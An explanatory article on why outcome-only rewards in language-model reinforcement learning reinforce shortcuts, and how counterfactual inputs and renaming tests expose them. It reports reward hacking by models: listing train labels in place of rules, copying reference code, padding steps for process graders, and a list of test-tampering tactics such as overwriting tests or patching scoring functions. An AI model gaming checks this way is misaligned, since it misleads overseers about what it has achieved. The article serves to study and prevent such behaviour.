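# How outcome-only rewards reinforce shortcuts in language model training, and how counterfactual consistency can counter them

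## What are outcome rewards, shortcuts and counterfactual consistency?

Counterfactual consistency is the requirement that when someone alters an input in a known way, a model's answer should stay the same or change as the alteration implies. Researchers have begun to build this requirement into language model training because the usual reward depends only on the final answer. A model can often reach the right answer using cues that have little to do with the task, such as the wording of a question or the background of a photograph, and it then receives the same reward as a model that solved the task. Machine learning researchers call this use of cues a shortcut. An altered copy of the input can expose the shortcut if the cue no longer predicts the right answer in that copy.

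### Training on outcomes

In pretraining, a language model learns to continue documents, and at that stage it makes a poor assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, which completes a sentence about the American president in 2006 with the right name but then continues with senators, legislation and calendar facts. Developers then use post-training to make the model useful, and Lambert divides it into three methods. Instruction fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference fine-tuning shifts it towards the responses people prefer, often using a reward model, a second model that learns from human comparisons to score outputs. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the newest method, suits tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the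 result. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) calls RLVR the dominant paradigm for scaling the reasoning abilities of language models.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a function that gives each situation a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the whole response, so the policy is the model itself. A rollout is one complete response that the trainer samples from the policy. A verifier is the program or model that checks the response and returns the reward, usually a single number for the entire response.

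An outcome-only reward depends on the model's final answer and not on how the model reached it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models, describes a nearly pure example. For mathematics problems, the model had to put its answer in a box, and a program compared it with the known solution. For programming problems, a compiler ran the model's code against test cases. A second reward of equal weight checked that the model had marked off its reasoning with the right tags, but nothing checked what the reasoning contained. DeepSeek left the reasoning unconstrained because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. The company also avoided reward models for these tasks because it had found them easy to exploit in long training runs.

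With this design, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the course of training. Any criticism of outcome-only rewards has to account for such large gains in measured ability, achieved without anyone having to write out or grade the steps.

### One training step

DeepSeek trained the model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO's predecessor, proximal policy optimization, usually needs a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares several attempts at the same question.

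*The Art of Interrogation* (Uscidda, Tintore Gazulla and colleagues, 2026) studies spatial reasoning in models that take both images and text. In one of its examples, a model receives a photograph and the question "Is the boy left of the cat?" Suppose the boy is to the left, so the correct answer is yes.

The trainer first samples a group of rollouts for this input. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 16 rollouts per question and 32 questions per step, for a total of 512 rollouts per step. This example uses four rollouts for one question. Suppose two of them locate the boy and the cat, compare their positions and conclude "yes". A third does not use the picture and outputs "yes", the most common answer to questions of this form in the training set. The fourth locates both figures but misjudges their positions and concludes "no".

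The verifier then compares each final answer with the correct one and returns rewards of 1, 1, 1 and 0. From these the algorithm computes an advantage for each rollout, which is its reward relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.433, so each "yes" has an advantage of +0.58 and the "no" has −1.73. (These figures divide by the group size inside the standard deviation, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes it out. Some software divides by one less, which would give +0.5 and −1.5 and leave the signs alone.)

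In the last step, the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Two devices keep this update small. One limits the effect of any large change in a rollout's probability. The other penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference copy, though Lambert notes that many developers of reasoning models have since removed this penalty. In the outcome-only version, every token (a word or fragment of a word) in a rollout has the same advantage, so the update treats the sentence that found the cat the same way as one that only filled space.

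The reward depends only on whether the answer is right, so the rollout that ignored the picture gets the same advantage as the two that examined it and answered correctly. The rollout that examined the picture but misjudged it gets the lowest advantage. Whether ignoring the picture becomes more common depends on how often it leads to right answers across many inputs, compared with the alternatives.

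With rewards of 0 and 1, a rollout's advantage depends only on whether it is correct and on the share $p$ of its group that is correct. The formula reduces to $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for a right answer and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for a wrong one. If one rollout in 16 is right, its advantage is about +3.9, whether the answer came from sound reasoning or a lucky guess. If all succeed or all fail, the rewards are identical and the question contributes nothing to training. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

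Later variants of GRPO alter other parts of this procedure. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, while GSPO and CISPO change how the update handles shifts in probability. None of these changes gives the algorithm information about how the model reached its answer. Process supervision does, and *DeepSeekMath* also tried it, using a separate model to score each step of the reasoning. This approach requires either training that model or annotating the evidence by hand. In *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) judge that annotating the relevant frames and events for video questions is too expensive to scale.

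### Shortcuts

Shortcut learning is older than language models. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Its example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have sorted these pictures by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. It learned to use position, and when the researchers placed the shapes elsewhere, it did no better than random guessing.

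Such a rule differs from plain overfitting, in which a model gets the training examples right but fails on new ones of the same kind. The position rule passed a fresh test because the new pictures had the same arrangement as the old ones. Geirhos and colleagues describe the difference with nested sets of rules. Some rules solve the training data, some of those also solve new data from the same source, and only the intended solution still works when the data change systematically. An ordinary held-out test uses data from the same source, so it cannot distinguish shortcuts from the intended solution. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there.

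In reinforcement learning, a shortcut is a strategy that earns reward on the training inputs without using the features that the task is meant to test. This definition depends on human intent, because the star pictures alone don't determine whether shape or position is the right feature. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution depends on who is judging.

An example from a game-playing agent predates current training methods for language models. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent became good at these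 levels. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still competently reached the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

The reward was correct throughout, since it was given only for reaching the coin. But on the training levels, "go right" earned as much reward as "go to the coin" and was apparently easier to learn.

It is hard to tell how badly the agent failed, because a player who ignores the coin will often run into it anyway. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the coin in 59% of levels, against 55.5% for a baseline agent, and the paper finds it plausible that the small difference came from better avoidance of monsters and lava. The evidence about the cause is firmer. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022)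 replicated the original failure and found that training with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. A little variety is not always enough. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over a fairly large region before the agent stopped relying on the corner.

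### Shortcuts and tampering

Researchers use the term "reward hacking" both for shortcuts of this kind and for tampering with the grader, which need different remedies. Helff and colleagues list examples of tampering by models that write code, including overwriting the tests, patching the scoring function, deleting the checks and making the program stop early so that it appears to pass. A shortcut leaves the grader unchanged. In the task that Helff and colleagues studied, a model must find a rule that explains why some toy trains go east, for example that they carry a red car. Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name, and a verifier that checked only whether each train got the right label accepted the list.

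A developer can guard against tampering by keeping the tests and the scoring program out of the model's reach, but this doesn't prevent shortcuts. A stricter verifier could reject the list of trains, because a list is not a rule. But when the model answers "yes" to the question about the boy and the cat without using the picture, no check of that answer alone would reject it, because the boy really is on the left. The trainer needs a second input to distinguish this answer from a "yes" based on the picture.

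### The boy and the cat, twice

A counterfactual input is a copy of an input with one chosen feature changed and the rest kept. For example, cropping the edges of the photograph while keeping both figures leaves the boy to the left of the cat, so the correct answer is still yes. Mirroring the photograph swaps left and right, so the correct answer becomes no. The answer also becomes no if the photograph stays the same but the question asks whether the cat is left of the boy.

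Uscidda and colleagues describe this with a transformation $T$ that turns an input $x$ into $T(x)$. If $y^*$ is the correct answer to $x$, then the correct answer to $T(x)$ is $\phi_T(y^*)$, where $\phi_T$ is the map on correct answers that $T$ induces. For the crop, $\phi_T$ is the identity, so the answer stays the same, which is called invariance. For the mirror, $\phi_T$ is negation, which turns yes into no and no into yes. This is called equivariance, where the answer changes in a known way. Transformations can also combine. If we mirror the photograph and swap the names, the two negations cancel and the answer is yes again.

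The map holds only under certain conditions, which the designer has to ensure. If the boy stood directly above the cat, the answer would be no both before and after mirroring, so negation would be the wrong map. Uscidda and colleagues kept only pairs of objects with a minimum gap along the relevant dimension. A good part of the work in any such method is choosing transformations whose effect is certain.

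Counterfactual consistency requires the two answers to be related in the way the change implies. If the policy answers $y$ to the original and $y'$ to the copy, the pair is consistent when $y' = \phi_T(y)$. Checking this doesn't require knowing the correct answer. For the mirrored photograph, "yes" then "no" is consistent, and so is "no" then "yes", although both answers in the second pair are wrong. "Yes" twice is inconsistent, and at least one answer must be wrong whatever the picture contains. If the policy's answer to the original matches a known correct answer, a consistent answer to the copy is also correct.

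A policy that always answers "yes" shows why the choice of relation matters. It passes every cropping test, because its answer never changes, and fails every mirroring test, because its answer should change. Invariance tests alone therefore cannot catch a policy that ignores the picture. Cropping tests are useful for catching the opposite fault, a policy that changes its answer whenever anything in the input changes. Du and colleagues make the same point about video. Flipping a clip horizontally should change the answer to a question about whether an object moves left or right (equivariance), but not the answer to a question about the object's colour (invariance).

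Du and colleagues measure this with pair accuracy, the share of input pairs on which the model answers both members correctly. On a set of photographs and their mirror images, a policy that always answers "yes" scores 50% by ordinary accuracy and zero by pair accuracy. Guessing each answer at random would score 50% and 25%.

Yes-or-no questions are a simple case, because if the correct answer changes, it can only become the opposite one. With more possible answers, a transformation may establish only that the correct answer changes, not what it becomes. When Du and colleagues play videos backwards, for example, the old answer no longer fits, but the training data contain no label for the reversed clip. The relation between the two answers is then weaker than a full map $\phi_T$, because any answer that differs from the old one satisfies it, even a wrong one.

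## Why does a reward on the final answer reinforce shortcuts?

A shortcut becomes more common during training when it produces right answers more often than the model's attempts to reason through the task. This can easily happen while the model is still learning to reason, because its reasoning often leads to wrong answers, while following a good cue rarely does.

Suppose that, in a group of eight rollouts for one question, four use a shortcut and are all right, while the other four reason from the input and only two are right. Three quarters of the answers are right, as in the example of the boy and the cat, so the advantages are again +0.58 for a right answer and −1.73 for a wrong one. The shortcut rollouts average +0.58. The reasoning rollouts average −0.58, because the negative advantage of a wrong answer is larger than the positive advantage of a right one. The update makes the shortcut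 more probable and reasoning less probable.

Suppose the trainer also tests each strategy on a changed copy of the input, where the cue points to the wrong answer, and gives a reward of 1 only if both answers are right. All four shortcut rollouts fail. If the two rollouts that reasoned correctly also get the copy right, the mean reward is 0.25, and the advantage is +1.73 for a success and −0.58 for a failure. The average advantage is then −0.58 for the shortcut rollouts and +0.58 for the reasoning rollouts, the reverse of what it was with the original reward.

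| Strategy | Right on the original | Average advantage | Right on both inputs | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut (4 rollouts) | 4 | +0.58 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Reasoning (4 rollouts) | 2 | −0.58 | 2 | +0.58 |

The general rule is short. Let $s$ be the share of the group that uses the shortcut, $a$ the shortcut's success rate, $b$ the success rate of reasoning and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. Then

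$$\bar A_{\text{shortcut}} = \frac{(1-s)(a-b)}{\sigma}, \qquad \bar A_{\text{reasoning}} = -\frac{s(a-b)}{\sigma}.$$

The signs depend only on whether $a$ is larger than $b$. An outcome-only reward can therefore reinforce even a quite unreliable shortcut if the model's reasoning is less reliable still, and it discourages the shortcut once the model's reasoning is more reliable than the cue.

*Kevin* (2025), which describes training models to write fast code for graphics processors, reports a case that fits this rule. In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference program it was supposed to improve on. When it could not write working code of its own, these copies were probably the only rollouts with a positive reward, and dividing by the standard deviation reinforced them disproportionately. The developers switched to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model, which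 in effect raised $b$. This model still rewrote only the simple operations and used an existing library for the computationally intensive ones, so the developers gave zero reward to any response that called the library's functions.

### When both strategies succeed

If all eight rollouts are right, every advantage is zero, so the reward does nothing to discourage the shortcut. Penalizing drift from the reference model doesn't help either, because it only pulls the model back towards its initial mix of strategies. CoinRun's training levels were close to this case, since running right earned as much reward as seeking the coin. When the changed copy of the problem is added, four rollouts pass and four fail, so the advantages become +1 for reasoning and −1 for the shortcut.

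One might expect a tie in reward to leave the mix of strategies as it was. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, start from a known result to this effect. If training maximizes reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Two responses with equal reward are multiplied by the same factor, so the odds between them stay as they were. On this account, training filters out failures and inherits the shortcut's share among the successes.

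Actual training takes small steps towards that optimum, often with little or no penalty, and the steps can change the odds. Consider two equally rewarded answers to one question, with probabilities $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, in a model with separate parameters for each of $N$ questions. Li and colleagues give the rate of change as

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2} = \frac{1}{N}(\pi_1-\pi_2)(1-V),$$

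where $V$ is the share of responses that pass. The more common answer turns up in more rollouts and so receives more of the reinforcement. Its lead keeps growing until every response passes. A shortcut that the model already favours can therefore crowd out an equally successful alternative.

Language models also share their parameters across questions, and that matters more. Li and colleagues studied the effect with 64 multiplication questions and a transformer small enough for them to compute the probability of every answer. On each question, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. Wrong answers made up 12.8% of accepted responses before training. When the verifier accepted a different wrong answer on each question, training cut that share to 2.5%, and true accuracy was 97.4%. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64, the share averaged 16.0%, and true accuracy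 was 84.0%. Training raises an answer's probability on all questions when the verifier accepts it on one, and lowers it when the verifier rejects it. This effect did not appear in copies of the model with separate parameters for each question.

The increase to 16.0% is by itself weak evidence of amplification, because the ten runs varied widely and their median, 11%, was below the starting value. At three times the learning rate, however, the share rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. Although these accepted answers were wrong and a shortcut can produce right ones, the update depends only on the reward. This mechanism favours habits that are rewarded on many questions at once, such as always answering "yes". The result may also explain why earlier studies disagree on whether reinforcement learning amplifies exploits or inherits them. Li and colleagues count the toy-train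 experiment of Helff and colleagues as evidence of amplification.

### A general theory

In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to explain the preference for shortcuts without referring to any particular algorithm. They divide an input into three parts: a causal feature $C$, which is the logical structure needed to derive the answer; a shortcut feature $S$, which predicts the answer only in the training data; and noise. In a mathematics problem, $C$ might be the operations to perform and $S$ the names of the variables.

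The argument has two main assumptions. The first is that, on the training data, the reward $R$ is independent of the causal feature $C$ given the shortcut $S$, written $R \perp C \mid S$. This means that once $S$ is known, $C$ doesn't help predict the reward. The second is that the shortcut is much easier to learn than the causal feature, meaning that a randomly initialized model needs far fewer examples to learn it.

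Their shortcut screening theorem concerns the model's internal representation $Z^*$. It states that outcome-based training "admits" a representation built almost entirely from $S$, and that this representation carries no information about $C$ beyond what $S$ already carries:

$$I(Z^*; C \mid S) = 0.$$

Most of the theorem's conclusion is already in its assumptions. If $S$ suffices to predict the reward, then a representation built from $S$ suffices too. The equation holds for any function of $S$, whatever the training method. The substantive claim, that training will arrive at such a representation, depends on assuming that shortcuts are easier and that training selects the easier of two equally rewarded solutions. GRPO's advantages don't favor either solution, and the theorem assumes rather than proves which one training selects. Its proof doesn't use rollouts or advantages, and the same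 argument would apply to supervised learning.

The independence assumption has a flaw of its own. Chen and colleagues define the reward by whether the model's own answer is correct, so the condition depends on the model as well as the data. A model that reasons perfectly always earns a reward of 1, and a constant reward is independent of everything, so this model satisfies the assumption without using any shortcut. They seem to need the correct answer, rather than the reward, to be independent of $C$ given $S$. CoinRun's training levels satisfy this condition because the coin was always at the end of the level.

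The coverage theorem is about data. Chen and colleagues define semantic coverage $\eta$ over groups of problems that require the same causal logic, and describe it as the portion of the reasoning space where the training shortcuts hold true. If a model predicts from $S$ alone, its expected error on shifted data satisfies

$$\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{ood}}) \ge (1-\eta)\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a minimum loss on problems where the shortcut fails. The number of training examples does not appear in the bound, and Chen and colleagues conclude that more data of the same kind may never correct the fault. They recommend more varied data, including counterfactual examples, to widen coverage.

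This recommendation doesn't match the definition of $\eta$ used in the proof. Adding mirrored photographs to the training set doesn't raise $\eta$, because it doesn't make "always answer yes" correct for more pictures. It discourages the shortcut, and once the model stops using the shortcut, the bound no longer applies, since the proof assumes a model that depends on $S$. The grouping causes another problem. A photograph and its mirror image belong to the same group because they require the same comparison of positions, but "yes" is right for only one of them. A measure that marks whole groups as covered or not misses this difference, which is what a counterfactual pair is meant to test. The advice may well be good, and the small changes that repaired CoinRun support it, but it doesn't follow from this theorem.

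Chen and colleagues' remaining theorem supports process supervision, in which a process reward model scores the intermediate steps. If a shortcut cannot produce valid steps, then a reward for valid steps excludes it. This is true, but it depends on the grader recognizing steps that a model has made up to fit an answer it reached some other way. Chen and colleagues allow for imperfect graders, provided that the grader doesn't miss the invalid steps that the model's shortcuts produce. However, training rewards the model for finding shortcuts that the grader misses.

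### The counterfactual mathematics test

To test the theory, Chen and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite 500 problems from MATH, a standard benchmark, under altered rules, such as doing addition before multiplication. They removed the unsolvable problems, which left 472. They then compared outcome-supervised and process-supervised versions of three models on the original and rewritten problems, averaging five runs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

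| Model | Supervision | Original | Altered rules | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Outcome | 68.0 | 38.1 | 29.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Process | 69.9 | 58.7 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Outcome | 79.2 | 43.6 | 35.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Process | 81.1 | 73.4 | 7.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Outcome | 46.4 | 22.0 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Process | 47.8 | 36.8 | 11.0 |

The two kinds of supervision differed by less than two points on the original problems but by 15 to 30 on the altered ones. The outcome-supervised models often restated the new rule and then calculated by the old one. Chen and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activations, using problems in which a symbol such as "+" stood for a different operation. In the outcome-supervised models, the probes could identify the symbol but did little better than chance at identifying the operation. In the process-supervised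 models, they could identify the operation in the deeper layers.

These large differences don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues name neither the algorithm nor the training data, and they report no scores for the models before this training. The habit of multiplying first comes from pretraining, so the original models may have had a gap just as wide. Outcome training could have widened it, narrowed it or left it unchanged. The habit also fits their definitions poorly. They treat it as needing almost no learning because the model already has it, but they define ease of learning from a random start. In ordinary mathematics, multiplying first is the correct rule, so this "shortcut" is part of what the original task is meant to teach.

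They also suggest that larger models may be better at memorizing shortcuts, because under outcome supervision the gap between accuracy on the original problems and accuracy under altered rules grew from the 3B to the 7B Qwen model. Accuracy under altered rules also rose, from 38.1% to 43.6%, but accuracy on the original problems rose more.

### Does training pick up the simplest behaviour first?

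*Policy Optimization Prefers the Path of Least Resistance* (Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training favours easier behaviours. It trained six models of 4 to 12 billion parameters under two reward schemes. The strict scheme rewarded a response only if it contained marked-off reasoning followed by an answer, while the flexible scheme also rewarded an answer alone. In every run under the flexible scheme, the models stopped writing out their reasoning. The strict scheme gave higher accuracy in 21 of 24 comparisons. The largest difference was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where Gemma-3 12B scored 94.6% under the strict scheme and 86.4% under the flexible one.

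Sanyal and colleagues then rewarded three nested formats equally. The easy format required a boxed answer, the medium format also required answer tags around the response, and the hard format added a reasoning section. The models reliably learned the easy format within about 200 to 300 steps, then the medium one, and finally the hard one. According to the paper's introduction, the models never learned the hard format, but according to its results, the reward for that format began to rise at the end. When the reward for the hard format was four times that for the easy one, the models still learned the easy format first, and then the rewards for the other two rose together.

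This order is partly forced by the nesting. Every response in the hard format also satisfies the easy one, so the success rate for the easy format can never be lower than for the hard one. A further experiment avoided this problem by making the formats mutually exclusive and rewarding them equally, and all runs still converged on the easy format.

Even in that experiment, ease may not be the only cause. The rewards for the medium and hard formats stayed at their starting values, which suggests that the models hardly ever produced those formats. GRPO cannot reinforce a behaviour that never appears in the group of sampled responses, and when behaviours earn equal rewards, the one that is already more common tends to become even more common. The experiment therefore doesn't separate a preference for simple formats from a preference for familiar ones. It does show that models can drop written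 reasoning when the reward doesn't require it, even if they become somewhat less accurate.

### Can reward teach the hidden state of a task?

It is hard to tell what a language model has learned beyond what it answers. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) used tasks simple enough to check this exactly. Each task is a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a few states as it reads symbols. In one task, parity, the state records whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. A small recurrent network chooses about half of the symbols, and the environment draws the rest at random. The network sees the symbols but not the state, and earns a reward of 1 only if the machine ends in an accepting state. Allchin compared the network's success with the best achievable and used a linear probe to test whether its activations encoded the state.

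Networks that earned more reward often represented the state better. On a task that requires tracking a remainder after division by 3, a weak training algorithm reached 51% of the best achievable success, close to the 48% of random play, and almost none of the state could be recovered with a probe. A stronger algorithm, proximal policy optimization, reached 96%, and much of the state could be recovered. On 153 new automata, however, 106 networks trained with the stronger algorithm fell below Allchin's threshold for having learned the state, although networks of the same kind could represent it when trained on it directly.

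In most of those 106 failures, the network had not found a shortcut; it had generally learned neither the state nor the task. Only two reached at least 85% of the best achievable success, and the median was 48%. This limits Chen and colleagues' account, because a reward on the outcome produces a successful shortcut only if the task offers one, and Allchin had excluded automata on which random play did nearly as well as optimal play.

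The failures were concentrated in permutation automata, in which no symbol merges two states, so the network must keep track of the entire history. Of the 103 permutation automata, 86 were failures, compared with 20 of the 50 others. Allchin tentatively suggests that later random symbols hide the effect of an early choice from the final reward. On parity, a single random symbol makes even and odd equally likely, so the reward carries no information about what the network did before that symbol. A preliminary version of the experiment with language models of 3 and 7 billion parameters also produced no case of high reward without tracking the state.

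### The case for rewarding outcomes

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) proved in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* that outcome-only rewards can produce step-by-step reasoning in one setting. The model is given two chains of linked points and a starting point, and must find the end of the chain that contains the starting point. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer of fixed depth cannot always do this in one step. It can follow the links directly to the end, or wander back and forth until it happens to get there, and both methods earn full reward. They proved that for a simplified one-layer transformer with a slight initial tendency to move forward, training on the final answer alone leads to the direct method. The proof requires enough easy examples, in which the starting point is near the end of a chain. Without easy examples, the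 model's behaviour barely changes even after training time exponential in the chain length.

They found the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of arithmetic equations. Training only on problems of difficulty 15 gave 52.9% accuracy at that difficulty, while training on an even mixture of difficulties 1 to 15 gave 96.2%. A mixture that stopped at 10 still gave 91.6%. On a version of the task with a single chain of dependencies, 98 of 100 correct solutions followed the efficient procedure.

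This is consistent with the eight-rollout example. Easy questions raise $b$, the success rate of reasoning, so sound methods earn reward early and training can extend them to harder questions. On questions far beyond the model's ability, $b$ is near zero and any cue that works even occasionally has the advantage, as probably happened with the copied programs in *Kevin*. The proof shows that outcome rewards can select an efficient method over a wasteful one, but the chain task offered no single-step shortcut, so it doesn't show what happens when a simple cue also predicts the answer.

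The practical argument for rewarding only the final answer is that it scales. A program can easily compare millions of answers with known solutions, whereas grading steps requires deciding what counts as a step and whether each one is right. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research projects develop, recounts that DeepSeek tried process reward models, which grade each step, early in its work on R1. DeepSeek dropped them because of these difficulties and because it held that a learned step grader "inevitably leads to reward hacking". The later account in *DeepSeek-R1* adds that retraining such graders takes substantial computing power and complicates training. DeepSeek did use learned preference rewards for general conversation, where no exact check exists, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because it had found that longer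 use could lead to reward hacking.

### Can step-level graders be gamed?

Later experiments support much of DeepSeek's worry. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) replaced the final-answer check with the product of the scores that a process reward model gave to each step. The scores rose rapidly while correctness stayed almost flat. After this training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 31.2% on GSM8K, against 71.1% for ordinary GRPO, and a second grader not used in training gave its reasoning very low marks. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 92.0%, against 92.3% for ordinary GRPO, so the failure isn't inevitable.

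*Stop Summation* (2025) describes examples of such gaming. When training added up the scores of all steps, the model wrote more and more steps of deliberation without solving the problem. When a different baseline penalized responses with more steps, the model put everything into one very long step. Adding a reward for correct final answers helped, but when the developers doubled the weight of the process rewards, the run collapsed at training step 365. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) found a milder version in agents that edit video. Rewards for inspecting the footage and reflecting on the work kept rising, but task success began to fall after 30 updates, probably because the agents spent too many of their limited actions on these activities. Reducing the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 brought performance back to about the level of outcome-only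 training (0.568 against 0.559 on three types of task).

Researchers have since tried to combine the two signals. Agrawal and colleagues use the process reward model only when every rollout in a group is wrong, because GRPO then has no training signal. For their 1.5-billion-parameter model, every rollout was wrong on 45.6% of prompts in the MATH training data, and one epoch of ordinary GRPO reduced this only to 39.9%. Their method matched or beat ordinary GRPO on all six benchmarks at both model sizes.

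However, this method wouldn't remove the shortcut in the eight-rollout example. That group contains both right and wrong answers, so the method uses ordinary GRPO, which reinforces the shortcut. When all eight answers are right, the method does nothing. It protects training from the grader's errors by trusting the final answer, even when a shortcut produced it.

DeepSeek no longer relies on final answers to reward mathematical proofs, where the steps are the required output. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a trained verifier that looks for flaws in a proof, and a further check on whether the reported flaws are real. Testing a model on a changed input avoids judging steps because, like the original reward, it compares only final answers. However, it requires generating more answers and knowing how the change should affect them.

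## What do controlled training experiments show?

Two experiments from 2026 tracked shortcuts during training by testing models on altered copies of the problems. One used logic puzzles about trains, and the other used questions about videos. The puzzle experiment gives fairly direct evidence that a reward can create a shortcut. The video experiment is harder to interpret, partly because its reward formula can give a wrong answer a higher reward than a right one.

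### Rules and lists

The puzzles come from SLR-Bench, a collection of computer-generated tasks that Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SLR*. Each puzzle describes a set of trains car by car and gives each train's direction, and the model must find a rule for which trains go east. In a toy example from the 2026 study by Helff and colleagues, train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west.

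The model writes its answer in Prolog, a logic programming language. The intended rule is:

`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).`

In words, train T is eastbound if T has a car C and the colour of C is red. The shortcut is to write out the labels instead:

`eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).`

The ordinary verifier runs each answer as a program and checks that it marks every eastbound train, and no westbound train, as eastbound. Both answers pass this check, which Helff and colleagues call extensional verification.

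The prompt in *SLR* specifies the shortest working rule of the form "eastbound(Train) :- Body", so the instructions don't explain why models list the trains instead. Some answers kept to this form while still listing the trains. In one case, GPT-5 wrote that a train goes east if it contains car0_1, or another named car, and so on up to car10_1. Each of those cars belongs to one particular train, so the rule is equivalent to a list of trains, though a reader who only glanced at it might not notice.

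Helff and colleagues developed isomorphic perturbation testing to detect such answers. They rename every train and car, so that train0 becomes t1 and car0 becomes c1, but keep the colours, other attributes and directions. They then run the model's original answer on the renamed task. The rule about red cars still works, while the list fails because the renamed task contains no train0. An answer that passes with the original names but fails with the new ones counts as a shortcut.

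The renamed task is a counterfactual input with the same correct answer as the original. The mirrored photograph of the boy and the cat requires a second response from the model, but here one response is enough because the answer is a program, which the verifier can run on both versions with almost no extra computation. However, the test catches only shortcuts that depend on names. A model could instead list descriptions of each eastbound train's cars, detailed enough to single out that train, and the list would still pass after the renaming.

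### Which models list the trains?

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 tasks, 250 in each of four difficulty tiers. For some of the models, the table shows how many shortcuts they produced and the share of hard tasks they solved with a rule that still worked after renaming. "Effort" is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total | Hard tasks solved (%) |
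|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 83 | 44 |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 32 | 23 |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 368 | 3 |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 13 | 2 |
| Olmo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Olmo-3 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shortcuts can greatly inflate benchmark scores. GPT-5 Nano found a real rule for only 3% of the hard tasks but used a shortcut on another 74%, so the ordinary verifier would score it at about 77%.

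The effect of difficulty fits the principle from the previous section that training reinforces a shortcut when the shortcut succeeds more often than the model's reasoning. A list of labels passes on every task, while finding a real rule gets harder with each tier. But difficulty isn't enough to produce shortcuts by itself, since Olmo-3 32B solved almost none of the hard tasks and never gave a list. The overall trend also depends heavily on one model, GPT-5 Nano, which produced nearly three quarters of the shortcuts in the study.

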